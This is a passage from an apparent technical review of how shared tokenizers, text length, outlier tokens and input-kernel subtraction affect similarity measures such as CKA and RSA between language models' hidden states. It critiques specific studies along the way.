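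Some of the paper's other evidence doesn't separate the tokenizer's effect from the data's. Excess similarity between two Pythia models reached 0.25 within the first 1% of training steps, when the models could answer almost none of the factual prompts. Wu, Zhao and Chen take this to suggest an effect of shared data, but the two models also shared a tokenizer from the start. They also link the high similarity of GPT-2 and Meta's OPT (0.40 before the subtraction) to the models' training corpora, although OPT reuses GPT-2's tokenizer.

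This measure also doesn't track ancestry closely. Near the final layer, the Pythia models have an excess of 0.35, although they share no weights. The four Llama models average 0.25, even though Meta made two of them by pruning a third. A high score for predicted tokens is therefore poor evidence that one model descends from another.

### Family against tokenizer

In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) used a simpler input, a single token written twice. If the model's most likely next token was not another repeat, Vera Zúñiga recorded that next token as the repeated token's destination. Two models agree on a token if its destination is the same string in both.

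The study compared 19 models in seven tokenizer groups. Belonging to the same family raised average agreement by 0.2031, and sharing a tokenizer raised it by 0.1205. These effects overlap because models in one family nearly always share a tokenizer. But if only the tokenizer mattered, pairs from one family would agree no more than other pairs with the same tokenizer, and the family effect could not be larger than the tokenizer effect. Since it is larger, something else that families share must also matter.

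The reverse argument is less clear-cut. If only family mattered, there would still be a tokenizer effect, because some pairs that share a tokenizer also share a family. Its size would be the family effect multiplied by the fraction of shared-tokenizer pairs that are from the same family. The reported tokenizer effect is 0.59 times the family effect, and the study's chance rates imply 15 same-family pairs, so family alone could explain both effects only if about 25 pairs shared a tokenizer. That is about the minimum possible, because eleven of the twelve models in the study's first sample used one of two vocabularies, which gives 25 pairs if they split six and five and more if the split is less even.

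So there is probably some remaining similarity that the tokenizer could explain, but shared data could also explain it, since all twelve of those models trained on the Pile. Vera Zúñiga likewise concludes that the sample can't rule out a contribution from the tokenizer, and makes no claim about the effect of the training corpus.

The study compared models using only strings that were a single token in every model. The first twelve models shared 3,471 such strings, drawn mostly from frequent words in the Pile. Adding one model with a 30,000-token vocabulary for a non-Latin script cut the number to 152. Using a separate list for each pair of models would avoid this loss, but then different pairs would be scored on different words.

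### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

A cleaner approach is to train models that differ only in their tokenizers. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models with tokenizers from existing systems, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The models have the same architecture, about a billion non-embedding parameters, and untied input and output embeddings. They draw on the same documents in the same order and train for the same number of steps.

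No such design can hold both the number of tokens and the amount of text fixed. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but ByT5's tokenizer cuts text into single bytes, so the model using it trained on only 100 GB of text, while the model using XGLM's tokenizer trained on 477 GB. Altıntaş and colleagues decided that equal text would be worse, because some models would then train for many more steps than others. As a check, they trained four models on equal amounts of text and found the same pattern in how well the models handled typos and odd formatting. This check does not show whether hidden states would be equally unaffected.

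The starting vectors are a less obvious problem when comparing these models' representations. Altıntaş and colleagues merged the 14 vocabularies and assigned one initial vector to each string, so "river" starts from the same vector in every model that has a token for it. Most of the other parameters also start from the same values. This shared initialization makes it easier to attribute differences in performance to the tokenizer, but it can make the models' embeddings more alike than those of separately trained models.

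Suppose two models start with the same token vectors, and each vector in both models still has a cosine of $c$ with its starting value, with the rest being unrelated noise. The two models' tables of cosines between tokens would then correlate at about $c^4$. With the values of $c$ that Lopardo and colleagues found in untied input embeddings, the shared start alone would give a correlation of 0.57 early in training ($c = 0.87$) but only 0.01 at the end ($c = 0.32$). A researcher using TokSuite would need to check how far the models' embeddings have moved from their starting values before interpreting a match at layer 0.

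*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) covers more tokenizers, using 1.27-billion-parameter models trained with 46 tokenizer configurations. Of these, 44 were custom-made and two came from Mistral NeMo and Llama 3. Within each set of experiments, the architecture, training data and hyperparameters stay the same. The custom vocabularies all have about 128,000 entries, so vocabulary size hardly varies either. Each model again gets a fixed number of tokens, about 9.2 billion in the main set, so the amount of text varies between tokenizers.

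Two of these tokenizers differ in only 11 of their 128,256 entries, while others use different algorithms or have vocabularies learned from different languages. A researcher could use this variation to test whether hidden states become less alike as the tokenizers diverge.

TokEval also includes pairs that TokSuite's 14 models can't provide, because no two of those share a tokenizer. Meister retrained five configurations three or four times with different random seeds, and trained models for 22 of the tokenizers on a second dataset of mathematics and code. Together, these models fill all four cells of the comparison:

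| | Same training data | Different training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Same tokenizer** | Retrained with a new seed | One model trained mainly on natural language, one on mathematics and code |
| **Different tokenizers** | Both trained on the same dataset | Each trained on a different dataset |

The drop in similarity from the top row to the bottom would measure the effect of the tokenizer, and the drop from left to right would measure the effect of the data. The second estimate would be somewhat confounded by the amount of training data, because the mathematics and code models trained on about 20 billion tokens, roughly twice as many as the others.

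Two details of TokEval could complicate a study of hidden states. In describing the training, Meister doesn't mention how the embeddings were initialised, so it is unclear whether any models share starting vectors. The architecture is also unusual: every second layer looks up an extra learned vector for each token and feeds it into attention. Token identity therefore re-enters the computation throughout the network and might affect later layers more than in a model such as Llama.

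Both papers measure only what the models can do, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of hidden states for either suite. The closest evidence is a study by Dang and colleagues, which Altıntaş and colleagues cite. It found that ByT5 needed more layers to encode how words are built than mT5, a model with similar architecture and data but a subword tokenizer. If that holds more widely, layers at the same relative depth may serve different functions in models with different tokenizers.

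### Changing the tokenizer of a finished model

Tokenizer transfer gives an existing model a new vocabulary without retraining its layers. When Goddard and Fernandes Neto gave Mistral NeMo the vocabulary of Llama 3, its layers kept what they had learned from its own training data. One could compare its hidden states with Llama's before and after the transfer. If the similarity score rose, the transfer would have to be the cause, because the data, developer and layers were the same both times. Goddard and Fernandes Neto reported how the transfer affected task accuracy, which doesn't show whether the hidden states became more similar.

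Their method would make a rise hard to interpret, though, because the weights it borrows from Llama's embeddings bring in some of Llama's geometry along with its token boundaries. A useful control would give each missing token its own random vector instead. At layer 0, this would preserve token identity without the borrowed geometry, so comparing the two versions would show what the geometry adds. The control would be less useful in later layers, since a model with so many random inputs would probably not work properly.

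Brief further training could repair the damage from a transfer, but it would also add to the data the model has seen. For a fair comparison, the original model would need the same extra training.

### What each design can establish

Shared token identity raises similarity scores at layer 0 by construction. In later layers, it is unclear how much of the score depends on the tokenizer rather than on shared data or ancestry, and the available study designs can address different parts of that question.

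| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two models from one family, such as Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | How similar the models are | Which shared factor is responsible |
| Same data with different tokenizers, such as Pythia and Cerebras-GPT | That similarity can survive a change of tokenizer | How much the tokenizer adds, if developer and recipe also change |
| Many released models, grouped by family and tokenizer | Whether the tokenizer alone can explain the pattern | The separate effects of data, recipe and ancestry |
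| Models trained to differ only in tokenizer | The effect of choosing one tokenizer over another | Whether part of the effect comes from seeing more or less text, and whether it holds in much larger models |
| Tokenizer transfer | The effect of new input units on layers that have already been trained | What the layers would have learned if they had used that tokenizer from the start |

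## What goes wrong when the tokenizers differ?

Comparing only models with different tokenizers removes less of the inflation that a shared tokenizer can cause than one might expect, because most tokenizers split common words in the same way. The two models also no longer process the same number of tokens, their last tokens may differ, and the tenth token of a text in one model may correspond to the twelfth in the other. These mismatches can lower or raise a similarity score, depending on the texts and the pooling.

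### Rows that no longer match

When token positions don't correspond, researchers often use one row per word instead of one per token. They then have to choose a hidden state for each word that a tokenizer has split. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses the hidden state of the last piece, citing earlier evidence that it captures the meaning of the whole word. In a model that processes text from left to right, the last piece is also the only one whose hidden state can depend on the whole word.

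At layer 0, though, the last piece's vector encodes only that piece, not the rest of the word. If one tokenizer splits "overnight" and "fortnight" so that both end in the token "night", the two words start from the same vector in that model. In a model whose tokenizer keeps both words whole, they start from different vectors. This mismatch exists before either model has computed anything, and it lowers the similarity score.

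Averaging over a word's tokens reduces the problem. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether eight language models group 1,049 everyday items into the same categories as people do. They represented each item by its first token, its last token, the average over its tokens or the average over the whole sentence. The average over the item's tokens gave the most consistent results, so it is a reasonable default. But at layer 0, the average for "overnight" still resembles every other word that contains "over" or "night".

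Representing a whole text by its last token is risky when tokenizers differ. One tokenizer might use a single token for a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark, while another uses two. The two models then group the texts differently at layer 0. In the six-prompt example, one such disagreement lowered CKA from 1 to 0.91. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that average and maximum pooling behaved similarly across model families, but last-token pooling could be unstable and varied between models. Differences between tokenizers are one possible reason.

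### How different are different tokenizers?

Shani and colleagues report that the vocabularies of most tokenizer families overlap substantially, often by more than 60%, after removing the symbols that mark a preceding space or the continuation of a word. Early BERT is the exception, sharing less than 16% with any other group. They describe these figures as Jaccard similarities, meaning the number of strings in both vocabularies divided by the number in at least one.

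Those figures can't be right for complete vocabularies. Mistral's has about 32,000 entries and Llama 3's about 128,000, so the Jaccard similarity could not exceed 25% even if Llama 3's contained all of Mistral's. Shani and colleagues set out to measure overlap on their own datasets, so the figures probably describe the tokens that occur in their word lists.

Counts for full vocabularies vary much more. The table draws on *CSD* (2026) and *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), two papers on distillation between models with different tokenizers, and on *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025).

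| Vocabularies | Strings in common | Share of the smaller vocabulary | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 | 108,581 | 85% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 and Phi-4-mini | 102,149 | 80% | 45% |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 131,612 | 87% | 49% |
| Llama 2 and Mistral | 24,184 | 76% | 60% |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 9,651 | 30% | 6% |

By this measure, Qwen3's vocabulary is closer to Llama 3.2's than to its own successor's. A model's family is therefore a poor guide to how its tokenizer splits text, partly because developers borrow from one another. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compared ten vocabularies and found that those of GPT-3.5/4, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 form a cluster, because Meta and the Allen Institute both built on OpenAI's vocabulary.

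The figure for Llama 2 and Llama 3 is probably too low. Their tokenizers mark a preceding space with different symbols, so a count that doesn't strip the symbols would treat " river" as two unrelated strings. The same problem may affect *TokAlign++* (2026), which reports an overlap with Pythia's vocabulary of 6% for Gemma and 33% for Llama 3. Gemma marks spaces as Llama 2 does, but its far larger vocabulary also limits the overlap with Pythia's.

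In all these figures, a rare string has the same weight as "the". Agreement is greater in running text, because common words are single tokens in almost every vocabulary. Of 75 English words in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), 55 are single tokens for Llama-3.1-70B and 66 for Gemma 2's 27B model. Prompts that end in the same word usually share a last token under either tokenizer, so token identity doesn't require the vocabularies to match.

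Some researchers restore the correspondence between rows by keeping only strings that are a single token in every model. In running text, this makes token identity as much of a confound as it is when the models share a tokenizer. Using a word list in which each string appears only once avoids this problem.

The restriction to shared strings also changes which words the researcher studies. Few strings may meet it, as Vera Zúñiga found, and those that do tend to be common words. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* found that the representations of language models and text-embedding models align more closely for common words than for rare ones. A score computed on shared strings therefore probably overstates how closely two models' representations align for the rest of the language.

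### Longer texts look more alike

Different tokenizers also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. In *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026), the same English sentences averaged 30.5 tokens with LLaMA's tokenizer, 29.3 with Mistral's and 26.6 with Qwen2.5's. The gaps can be much wider in other languages. According to Churchill and Skiena, a Hindi sentence takes 2.56 times as many tokens as its English counterpart under Llama 3's tokenizer and 4.83 times as many under OLMo 2's.

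This matters because the cosine between averaged hidden states rises with length. Mitra and Kumar, in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive a formula for the effect. They start from anisotropy, the tendency of a model's hidden states to point in a common direction, and treat each hidden state as a shared vector $\mu$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Averaging reduces the noise but leaves $\mu$ intact. For two unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

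$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

Their simulation used vectors of 4,096 numbers, a shared vector of length 10 and noise with variance 1, which makes $\rho$ about 41. With these settings, the formula gives a cosine of 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens and 0.55 for texts of 100 and 30 tokens. The vectors are random, so the difference has nothing to do with content. (The lengths in the paper's own simulation run from 100 to 333 as printed. The formula would then make the cosine rise as the lengths diverge, so the printed expression is probably a slip.)

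The mechanism is sound, but the simulation exaggerates its size. Mitra and Kumar assume that the shared vector is much longer than the noise. In their simulation it is much shorter, at 10 compared with about 64. They also state that the cosine between two hidden states often exceeds 0.5 in real models, which corresponds to a $\rho$ below 1. The formula gives very different results as $\rho$ changes:

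| $\rho$ | Cosine between two single tokens | 100 and 100 tokens | 100 and 30 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.011 |
| 41 | 0.02 | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.162 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.052 | 0.039 |

The table also contradicts the paper's account of anisotropy. Mitra and Kumar write that the length effect grows in proportion to anisotropy, which they measure with $\rho$. But $\rho$ is the noise divided by the shared part, so it falls as anisotropy rises. In their formula, the length effect is small in strongly anisotropic models, largest when the shared direction is weak, and absent when there is no shared direction. Subtracting the shared vector, as they recommend, still removes the effect.

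A small difference in cosine can still mislead if the differences of interest are equally small. Mitra and Kumar took 164 programming problems, each solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and ran the solutions through four code models. They measured "Python proximity", or how much more a program in another language resembles the Python version than it does the remaining versions. The ratio of the shorter token count to the longer one explained 52% to 75% of the variance in this measure, depending on the model. Syntax tree depth and the share of tokens the programs had in common added almost nothing to the explained variance.

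That is strong evidence that length and measured similarity are linked, but it doesn't prove that the whole link is an artefact, because a Python program that is far shorter than its Java counterpart may also solve the problem differently. The link was weaker for natural language. In Mistral-7B, length explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity between English and French sentences, and 33% between English and German.

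Mitra and Kumar's interpretation of the code result seems backwards. They argue that Python looks similar to other languages because its programs take the fewest tokens. Under their formula, shorter texts have lower cosines, so short Python programs should look less similar to everything else. The regression is consistent with the formula, since Python proximity was higher when the programs were closer in length. Correcting for length should therefore raise Python's average proximity.

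### Does CKA avoid the problem?

Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing cosines between averages with CKA on individual tokens, which avoids this particular length effect because nothing is averaged. But their description of CKA is wrong in ways that affect their conclusions. They write that no invertible linear map changes it, though one lowered it to 0.47 in the toy case with cats and dogs. They also print the formula without centring, the step that removes a shared direction such as $\mu$. If their code also left it out, anisotropy alone would push the scores towards 1.

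Their CKA scores between English sentences and French or German translations averaged 0.9997 in Mistral-7B, which they take as evidence that the model represents the languages almost identically. But to get corresponding rows, they kept only tokens that appear in both sentences, such as names, numbers and punctuation. Both sentences went through the same model, so each pair of matching rows started from the same vector.

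Some sentences may also have supplied only three rows, the minimum that Mitra and Kumar required. Two tables of random noise, each with three rows and 4,096 columns, would score 0.999 by the approximation that Murphy and colleagues cite. The near-perfect result is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents English and French meaning similarly.

Mitra and Kumar compare texts within one model, but text length also affects comparisons between models. If each model's hidden states contained only noise and a direction common to all texts, both models would still place long texts closest together, and RSA on the cosines between average hidden states would show agreement. This can happen in English even with different tokenizers, because a sentence that is long for one is nearly always long for the other. In a multilingual sample, the tokenizers may differ in which texts they split into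 many tokens. The averages for Hindi texts would then be closer to the common direction in one model than in the other, and the score could fall even if the models represent Hindi in the same way.

### Outliers at the start of the text

The formula treats all tokens as equally noisy, but in many models one token's hidden state is far larger than the rest. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested almost every vocabulary entry of seven Llama and Qwen models as the first token of a text. More than 98% became extreme outliers in that position but rarely did later in a text. The outliers appear after an early layer, point in almost the same direction whatever the token, and disappear near the output. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they grow to hundreds or even thousands of times the level of other tokens.

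When one token's vector is a thousand times as long as the others, it dominates an average over 30 tokens. This explains why the averages for random words in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* are nearly identical.

The outlier is harder to exclude fairly when tokenizers differ. Llama's and Mistral's tokenizers normally put a special marker at the start of every text, while Qwen's do not. Excluding special markers therefore removes the outlier from Llama but leaves it in Qwen, where it falls on the first real token. Excluding the first position removes it from both, but also drops the first real token from Qwen's average, which leaves nothing to average if the text is only one token long.

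The outliers also begin at different depths. Sun and colleagues traced them to the second of 32 layers in Llama 3 8B and the seventh of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Unfiltered averages taken a tenth of the way through each model therefore include the outlier in Llama but not in Qwen. Full stops and line breaks can also become outliers, so excluding the first position may not remove them all.

The best way to pool can also vary by model. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), which uses similarity between layers to decide which ones to merge, measured how evenly variance is spread over token positions. The top 5% of positions held 68% of the variance in Mistral-7B, compared with 14% to 16% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen and Llama, the compressed models were better when similarity was computed on averages over tokens, while CKA on individual tokens worked better for Mistral. Anyone comparing Mistral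 with Llama still has to choose one method for both.

Models of other sequences, such as proteins, have the same problem. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) corrects an earlier version that included the tokens marking the beginning or end of a protein. These tokens had unusually long vectors. Leaving them out raised the estimated number of dimensions the representations occupy, though the pattern across layers stayed the same.

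### Do differences in segmentation fade with depth?

If models rebuild words from their pieces, two models that split a word differently might still represent it alike in later layers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested for this rebuilding in an extreme case, feeding questions to three models one character at a time. At each layer, they compared every hidden state with the input embeddings and listed the five best-matching tokens. They counted how many of the question's normal tokens appeared anywhere on these lists.

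| Model | Highest share of tokens recovered | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2.3–9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 30.8–35.8 |

The ranges cover four question sets. All three models are instruction-tuned, and they recovered the tokens even though none was trained to read single characters in this way. The recovery also seems to matter for the answers, since accuracy fell sharply when Yang and colleagues removed the directions for the recovered tokens from early layers. Removing them from later layers did little harm. Recovery also fell when they stopped the characters of a word from attending to one another in the first five layers.

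However, recovery doesn't predict accuracy across families. Qwen recovered the fewest tokens but lost little accuracy, while Llama recovered more but lost about a third or more of its correct answers. This may be because the method uses input embeddings to detect the words. Qwen2.5-7B has a separate unembedding, so it may encode rebuilt words in directions that its input embeddings don't match well.

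A model can reconstruct a word from its tokens and still represent it differently depending on how it was split. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between hidden states for the normal tokenization of a word and for 50 random alternatives, using 1,000 common English words and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning did not reduce the distances, but fine-tuning on randomly split text did, especially in deeper layers. The original model must therefore still have represented the alternatives differently in those layers.

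Churchill and Skiena got a more encouraging result with Llama 3.2 1B. For 12 languages with little training data, they gave single tokens to characters that the tokenizer had previously split, and the model's last hidden states often stayed similar. But they chose the new tokens' vectors to imitate the old sequences, whereas an independently trained model's vectors would not be chosen that way.

These experiments all change the segmentation within one model, so they don't measure how much a difference in tokenizers lowers the similarity between two models. They suggest that the effect depends on the layer and the model. In Yang and colleagues' test, Gemma recovered most tokens in its early layers, whereas Llama recovered about a quarter in its early layers and most of the rest in its middle to late layers. Real tokenizers split far fewer words than character-by-character input does, but when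 they do split a word, layers at the same relative depth may represent the whole word in one model and a fragment in the other.

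## Can the shared input structure be subtracted?

A researcher can subtract part of the shared input structure by estimating how much of the token-identity kernel each model's kernel matrix contains and removing that amount. Cui and colleagues developed this kind of correction mainly on image networks and also tried it on one language model. The correction works best in early layers, where shared tokens matter most. But text has no single obvious input kernel, and the choice of kernel changes what the corrected score measures.

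### The regression step by step

The correction starts from an input kernel $K^0$, the table of similarities between the inputs before any network has processed them. For images, this can simply hold dot products between pixel values. One then fits each model's kernel matrix $K$ as a multiple of $K^0$ plus a remainder. If $\langle A,B\rangle$ is the sum of every entry of $A$ times the matching entry of $B$, the least-squares slope and the remainder are

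$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K^0, K\rangle}{\langle K^0, K^0\rangle}, \qquad dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0$$

Each model gets its own slope at each layer, because a layer that passes its input on almost unchanged contains more of $K^0$ than one that transforms it.

The remainder then needs a repair. A kernel matrix built from vectors is positive semi-definite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, but the difference between two such matrices can have some. The statistic behind CKA is defined for true kernels, so Cui and colleagues set the negative eigenvalues to zero. (They also rescale the result, which doesn't affect CKA.) If $dK^+$ is the repaired matrix, the corrected score for models $A$ and $B$ is

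$$\mathrm{dCKA} = \mathrm{CKA}(dK_A^+,\ dK_B^+)$$

For RSA, they apply the same regression to Euclidean distance tables and compare the residuals by rank correlation, without repairing them first. Both corrected measures are still invariant to rotation and uniform scaling. One could also find nearest neighbours from the residuals and compute mutual k-NN.

If we centre all the kernels and leave out the repair, we can get the corrected score from three ordinary ones. Let $c_{AB}$ be the CKA between the two models, and $c_{A0}$ and $c_{B0}$ the CKA between each model's kernel and $K^0$. Then

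$$\text{corrected CKA} = \frac{c_{AB} - c_{A0}\,c_{B0}}{\sqrt{(1-c_{A0}^2)(1-c_{B0}^2)}}$$

This is the formula for a partial correlation. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) uses it for RSA, and *The Distance Precision Matrix* (2016) describes the same calculation for centred distance matrices. The product $c_{A0}\,c_{B0}$ is the score we would expect if the two models had only $K^0$ in common. Subtracting $K^0$ therefore changes the score much only if $K^0$ resembles both models' kernels.

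### The six prompts again

In the earlier example, six prompts ended in the tokens a, a, b, b, c, c, which pairs them as {12, 34, 56}. Suppose two models both contain this token pairing and each adds another pairing with equal weight. Model A adds {13, 25, 46} and model B adds {14, 26, 35}. No pair of prompts appears in more than one of the three pairings.

Let $T$, $U$ and $V$ be the centred kernel matrices for the token pairing, A's addition and B's addition. Each has a sum of squares of 8, and the sum of products of any two is 2. The models' kernels are $T+U$ and $T+V$, so

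$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{8+2+2+2}{8+8+2\cdot 2} = \frac{14}{20} = 0.70$$

The slope on $T$ is $(8+2)/8 = 1.25$ for both models. The remainders are $U - 0.25\,T$ and $V - 0.25\,T$, and their CKA is $1.5/7.5 = 0.20$.

The added pairings alone would score $2/8 = 0.25$, so the correction removes slightly too much. Each model contains the token pairing once, but the slope is 1.25 because the added pairing also correlates weakly with $T$. The regression attributes all of this overlap to the tokens. Here the overlap comes from the diagonal, since every prompt matches itself in every pairing, but in a real model it could come from meaning.

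| Version | Before correction | After correction | Added pairings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, no repair | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| CKA, negative eigenvalues set to zero | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Debiased CKA, no repair | 0.17 | −0.33 | −0.25 |

Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero raises the corrected score to 0.31, which is more than the added pairings justify. The sum of the elementwise products of two positive semi-definite matrices can't be negative, so this step tends to give unrelated remainders a score above zero. The cosine can also be calculated without it. Debiased CKA already does this with matrices that have zeros on the diagonal, which have negative eigenvalues unless every entry is zero.

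The input kernel needs centring too. Regressing an uncentred token kernel out of the centred model kernels would give a slope of only 0.83 and a corrected score of 0.325 instead of 0.20.

### How well does it work?

The correction lowered the CKA between Cui and colleagues' two scrambled image networks from 0.99 to 0.43. It lowered the CKA between the original network and its further-trained version from 0.95 to 0.72, so this pair now scored higher than the scrambled pair, as expected. A score of 0.43 still seems high for networks that should have little in common. With only 20 images, each image's similarity to itself may account for some of it.

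In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether the scores could tell related networks from random ones. They compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs of trained ones. Each trained pair had one network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and one on the smaller CIFAR-10. Ordinary CKA scored nearly all the trained pairs above the random range in the first two of the network's eight blocks, but none in later blocks. Corrected CKA scored all of them above that range in the first four blocks. In the first two blocks, ordinary RSA scored almost none of the trained pairs above the random range, while corrected RSA scored all of them above it.

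The size of the gain depends on how the random networks are made. In their preprint, Cui and colleagues also made them by shuffling a trained network's weights. Ordinary CKA then succeeded for every pair in the first three blocks and for 28% of pairs in the fourth, so the correction gained less than one block.

For their test on text, Cui and colleagues used XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on 100 languages, with more data in English than in any other. They fine-tuned copies to judge sentence similarity in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, then compared each copy with the original on text in that language. They expected copies fine-tuned on languages less like English to resemble the original less. To measure how alike two languages are, they trained a classifier to tell them apart and treated worse performance as a sign of greater similarity.

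In the preprint, ordinary CKA got the order roughly backwards, with a rank correlation of −0.358 between model similarity and language similarity. Corrected CKA raised this to 0.924. The published paper reports a smaller but still large change, from −0.231 to 0.717. This evidence is promising but weak, because four languages are very few for a rank correlation and the expected order is an assumption.

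The language test also suits the correction well, because each score comes from different texts and so has a different input structure. The correction helped much less when all scores came from one set of images. In a test of whether networks with similar representations also have similar accuracy on corrupted images, the correction raised the average rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145. Cui and colleagues expect ordinary and corrected CKA to support similar conclusions when the inputs come from a single domain.

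If every network receives the same pixels, the input structure probably inflates similarity by about the same amount for all pairs and leaves their ranking intact. This may not hold for language models, because the inflation can differ between pairs if some pairs share a tokenizer and others don't, even when all the models read the same texts.

### Where one slope is not enough

The regression assumes that a layer's kernel is a multiple of $K^0$ plus something unrelated to $K^0$. Cui and colleagues tested this by adding higher powers of the input similarities to the regression, which barely improved the fit for an image network. The same test would be uninformative for the token-identity kernel, because its entries are all 0 or 1 and raising them to higher powers doesn't change them.

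With tokens, a different problem is more likely because the regression uses a single slope for all of them. Suppose a model places prompts ending in "river" close together but spreads out those ending in a full stop. The regression will then subtract too little similarity from the first group and too much from the second. Tokens with long vectors cause the same problem at layer 0, where prompts that share such a token have larger kernel entries than the rest.

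The correction may fail in deeper layers. Neither corrected measure reliably identified the trained pairs in the last four blocks of the image network. Cui and colleagues suggest either that the networks differ there because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes of image, or that the input structure is too entangled with the rest of the representation for subtraction to remove it.

They also tried regressing out the previous layer's kernel instead of the input kernel. The share of trained pairs that corrected CKA detected, averaged over blocks, rose from 0.51 to 0.62 with shuffled weights but fell from 0.50 to 0.45 with the other kind of random network. They note that this method discards information from all the earlier layers. In a language model, where each layer adds an update to a running sum, regressing out the previous layer would probably leave very little to compare.

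Near a language model's output, the kernel also partly reflects which prompts share a next token. A kernel built from the prompts' own tokens largely misses that pattern, so subtracting this input kernel would leave most of the pattern in place.

### Which kernel suits a language model?

**Token identity** is the narrowest kernel to subtract. If each prompt is represented by its last token, subtracting this kernel at layer 0 removes the similarity due to prompts ending in the same token and leaves the geometry of the embeddings. In the rough formula for debiased CKA, $(s+\rho\,\sigma^2)/(s+\sigma^2)$, this removes $s$ from the numerator and denominator, leaving about $\rho$, the correlation between the two models' token cosines. Regardless of which tokens the prompts end with, $\rho$ would be about zero for unrelated embeddings and 0.94 for the two small Llama models. In later layers, attention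 brings in information from earlier tokens, which this kernel doesn't include.

**Token counts** cover the whole text and are the natural choice when the hidden states are averages over tokens. In that case, one should divide each text's counts by its length to match the kernel at layer 0. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla used token counts in a study where eight people looked at photographs in a brain scanner and language models processed the photographs' captions. They counted how often each token occurred in each caption, correlated the counts between captions, and compared the resulting matrix with brain activity, much as they had done with the models' hidden states.

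Token counts matched activity in largely the same brain regions as the language models did. The token counts' match with the brain correlated at 0.78 with the match for the models' first layers and at 0.68 with the match for their best-matching layers. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla conclude that token frequencies account for a substantial part of the match between language models and the brain. This is plausible, but they compared the matches without subtracting the token-count matrix, so the figures don't show how much of the models' match would remain without it.

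Their results also suggest that, for English captions, a single kernel based on whole words might work for all models, even those with different tokenizers. The patterns of brain alignment were nearly identical across vocabularies, with rank correlations of at least 0.978, and splitting captions at spaces gave similar patterns. A shared kernel would be riskier for languages in which tokenizers differ more.

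**Controlling for each model's own layer 0** removes more, because layer 0 includes the embedding geometry as well as the token pattern. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this control when comparing 14 model variants with people, using questionnaire items grouped into 16 subscales. It averages each model's input embeddings over the words of an item, computes the similarities between subscales, and partials those similarities out of the match between the model's answers and human ones. The match fell by only 0.002 on average. This result is weak evidence about comparisons between two language models, which may share far more of their embedding geometry with each other than with people's answers.

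Regressing a different kernel out of each model can also hide agreement. Suppose model A places "Tuesday" near "Thursday" in its embeddings, while model B brings them together over its first few layers. After those layers, both models represent the two words as similar, but the correction removes that similarity from A and leaves it in B. Regressing both layer-0 kernels out of both models would at least apply the same correction to each.

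| Kernel subtracted | Question that the corrected score addresses |
|---|---|
| Token identity | Do the models agree beyond which prompts end in the same token? |
| Token counts | Do they agree beyond which texts share tokens? |
| Each model's own layer 0 | Do their layers add similar structure to what the embeddings already contain? |

Multiple regression can subtract several kernels at once. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) does this when comparing language models with brain activity. The matrices it subtracts include one from an untrained model and one for text length. An untrained model is an attractive control because it mixes tokens through the same architecture but has learned nothing from them.

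A simpler option is to leave out the layers where the problem is worst. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) excludes layer 0 because it mainly encodes the input tokens, and the final layer because the output vocabulary constrains it. Excluding them doesn't remove the token pattern from the layers in between.

### Subtracting from the vectors

One can also remove the unwanted information from the hidden states before computing any kernel. If $S$ is a table of static word vectors, with one row per input, a regression finds the matrix $B$ for which $SB$ best predicts the hidden states $X$. The residual $X - SB$ is the part that no linear function of the word vectors can predict. This approach became established in comparisons between language models and the brain. According to *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*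 (2023), Toneva and colleagues introduced it to study meaning beyond individual words.

When comparing two language models, one should remove the shared input information from both. Removing it from only one stops it from contributing to the numerator of CKA, but the information left in the other model still enlarges that model's kernel in the denominator and lowers the score.

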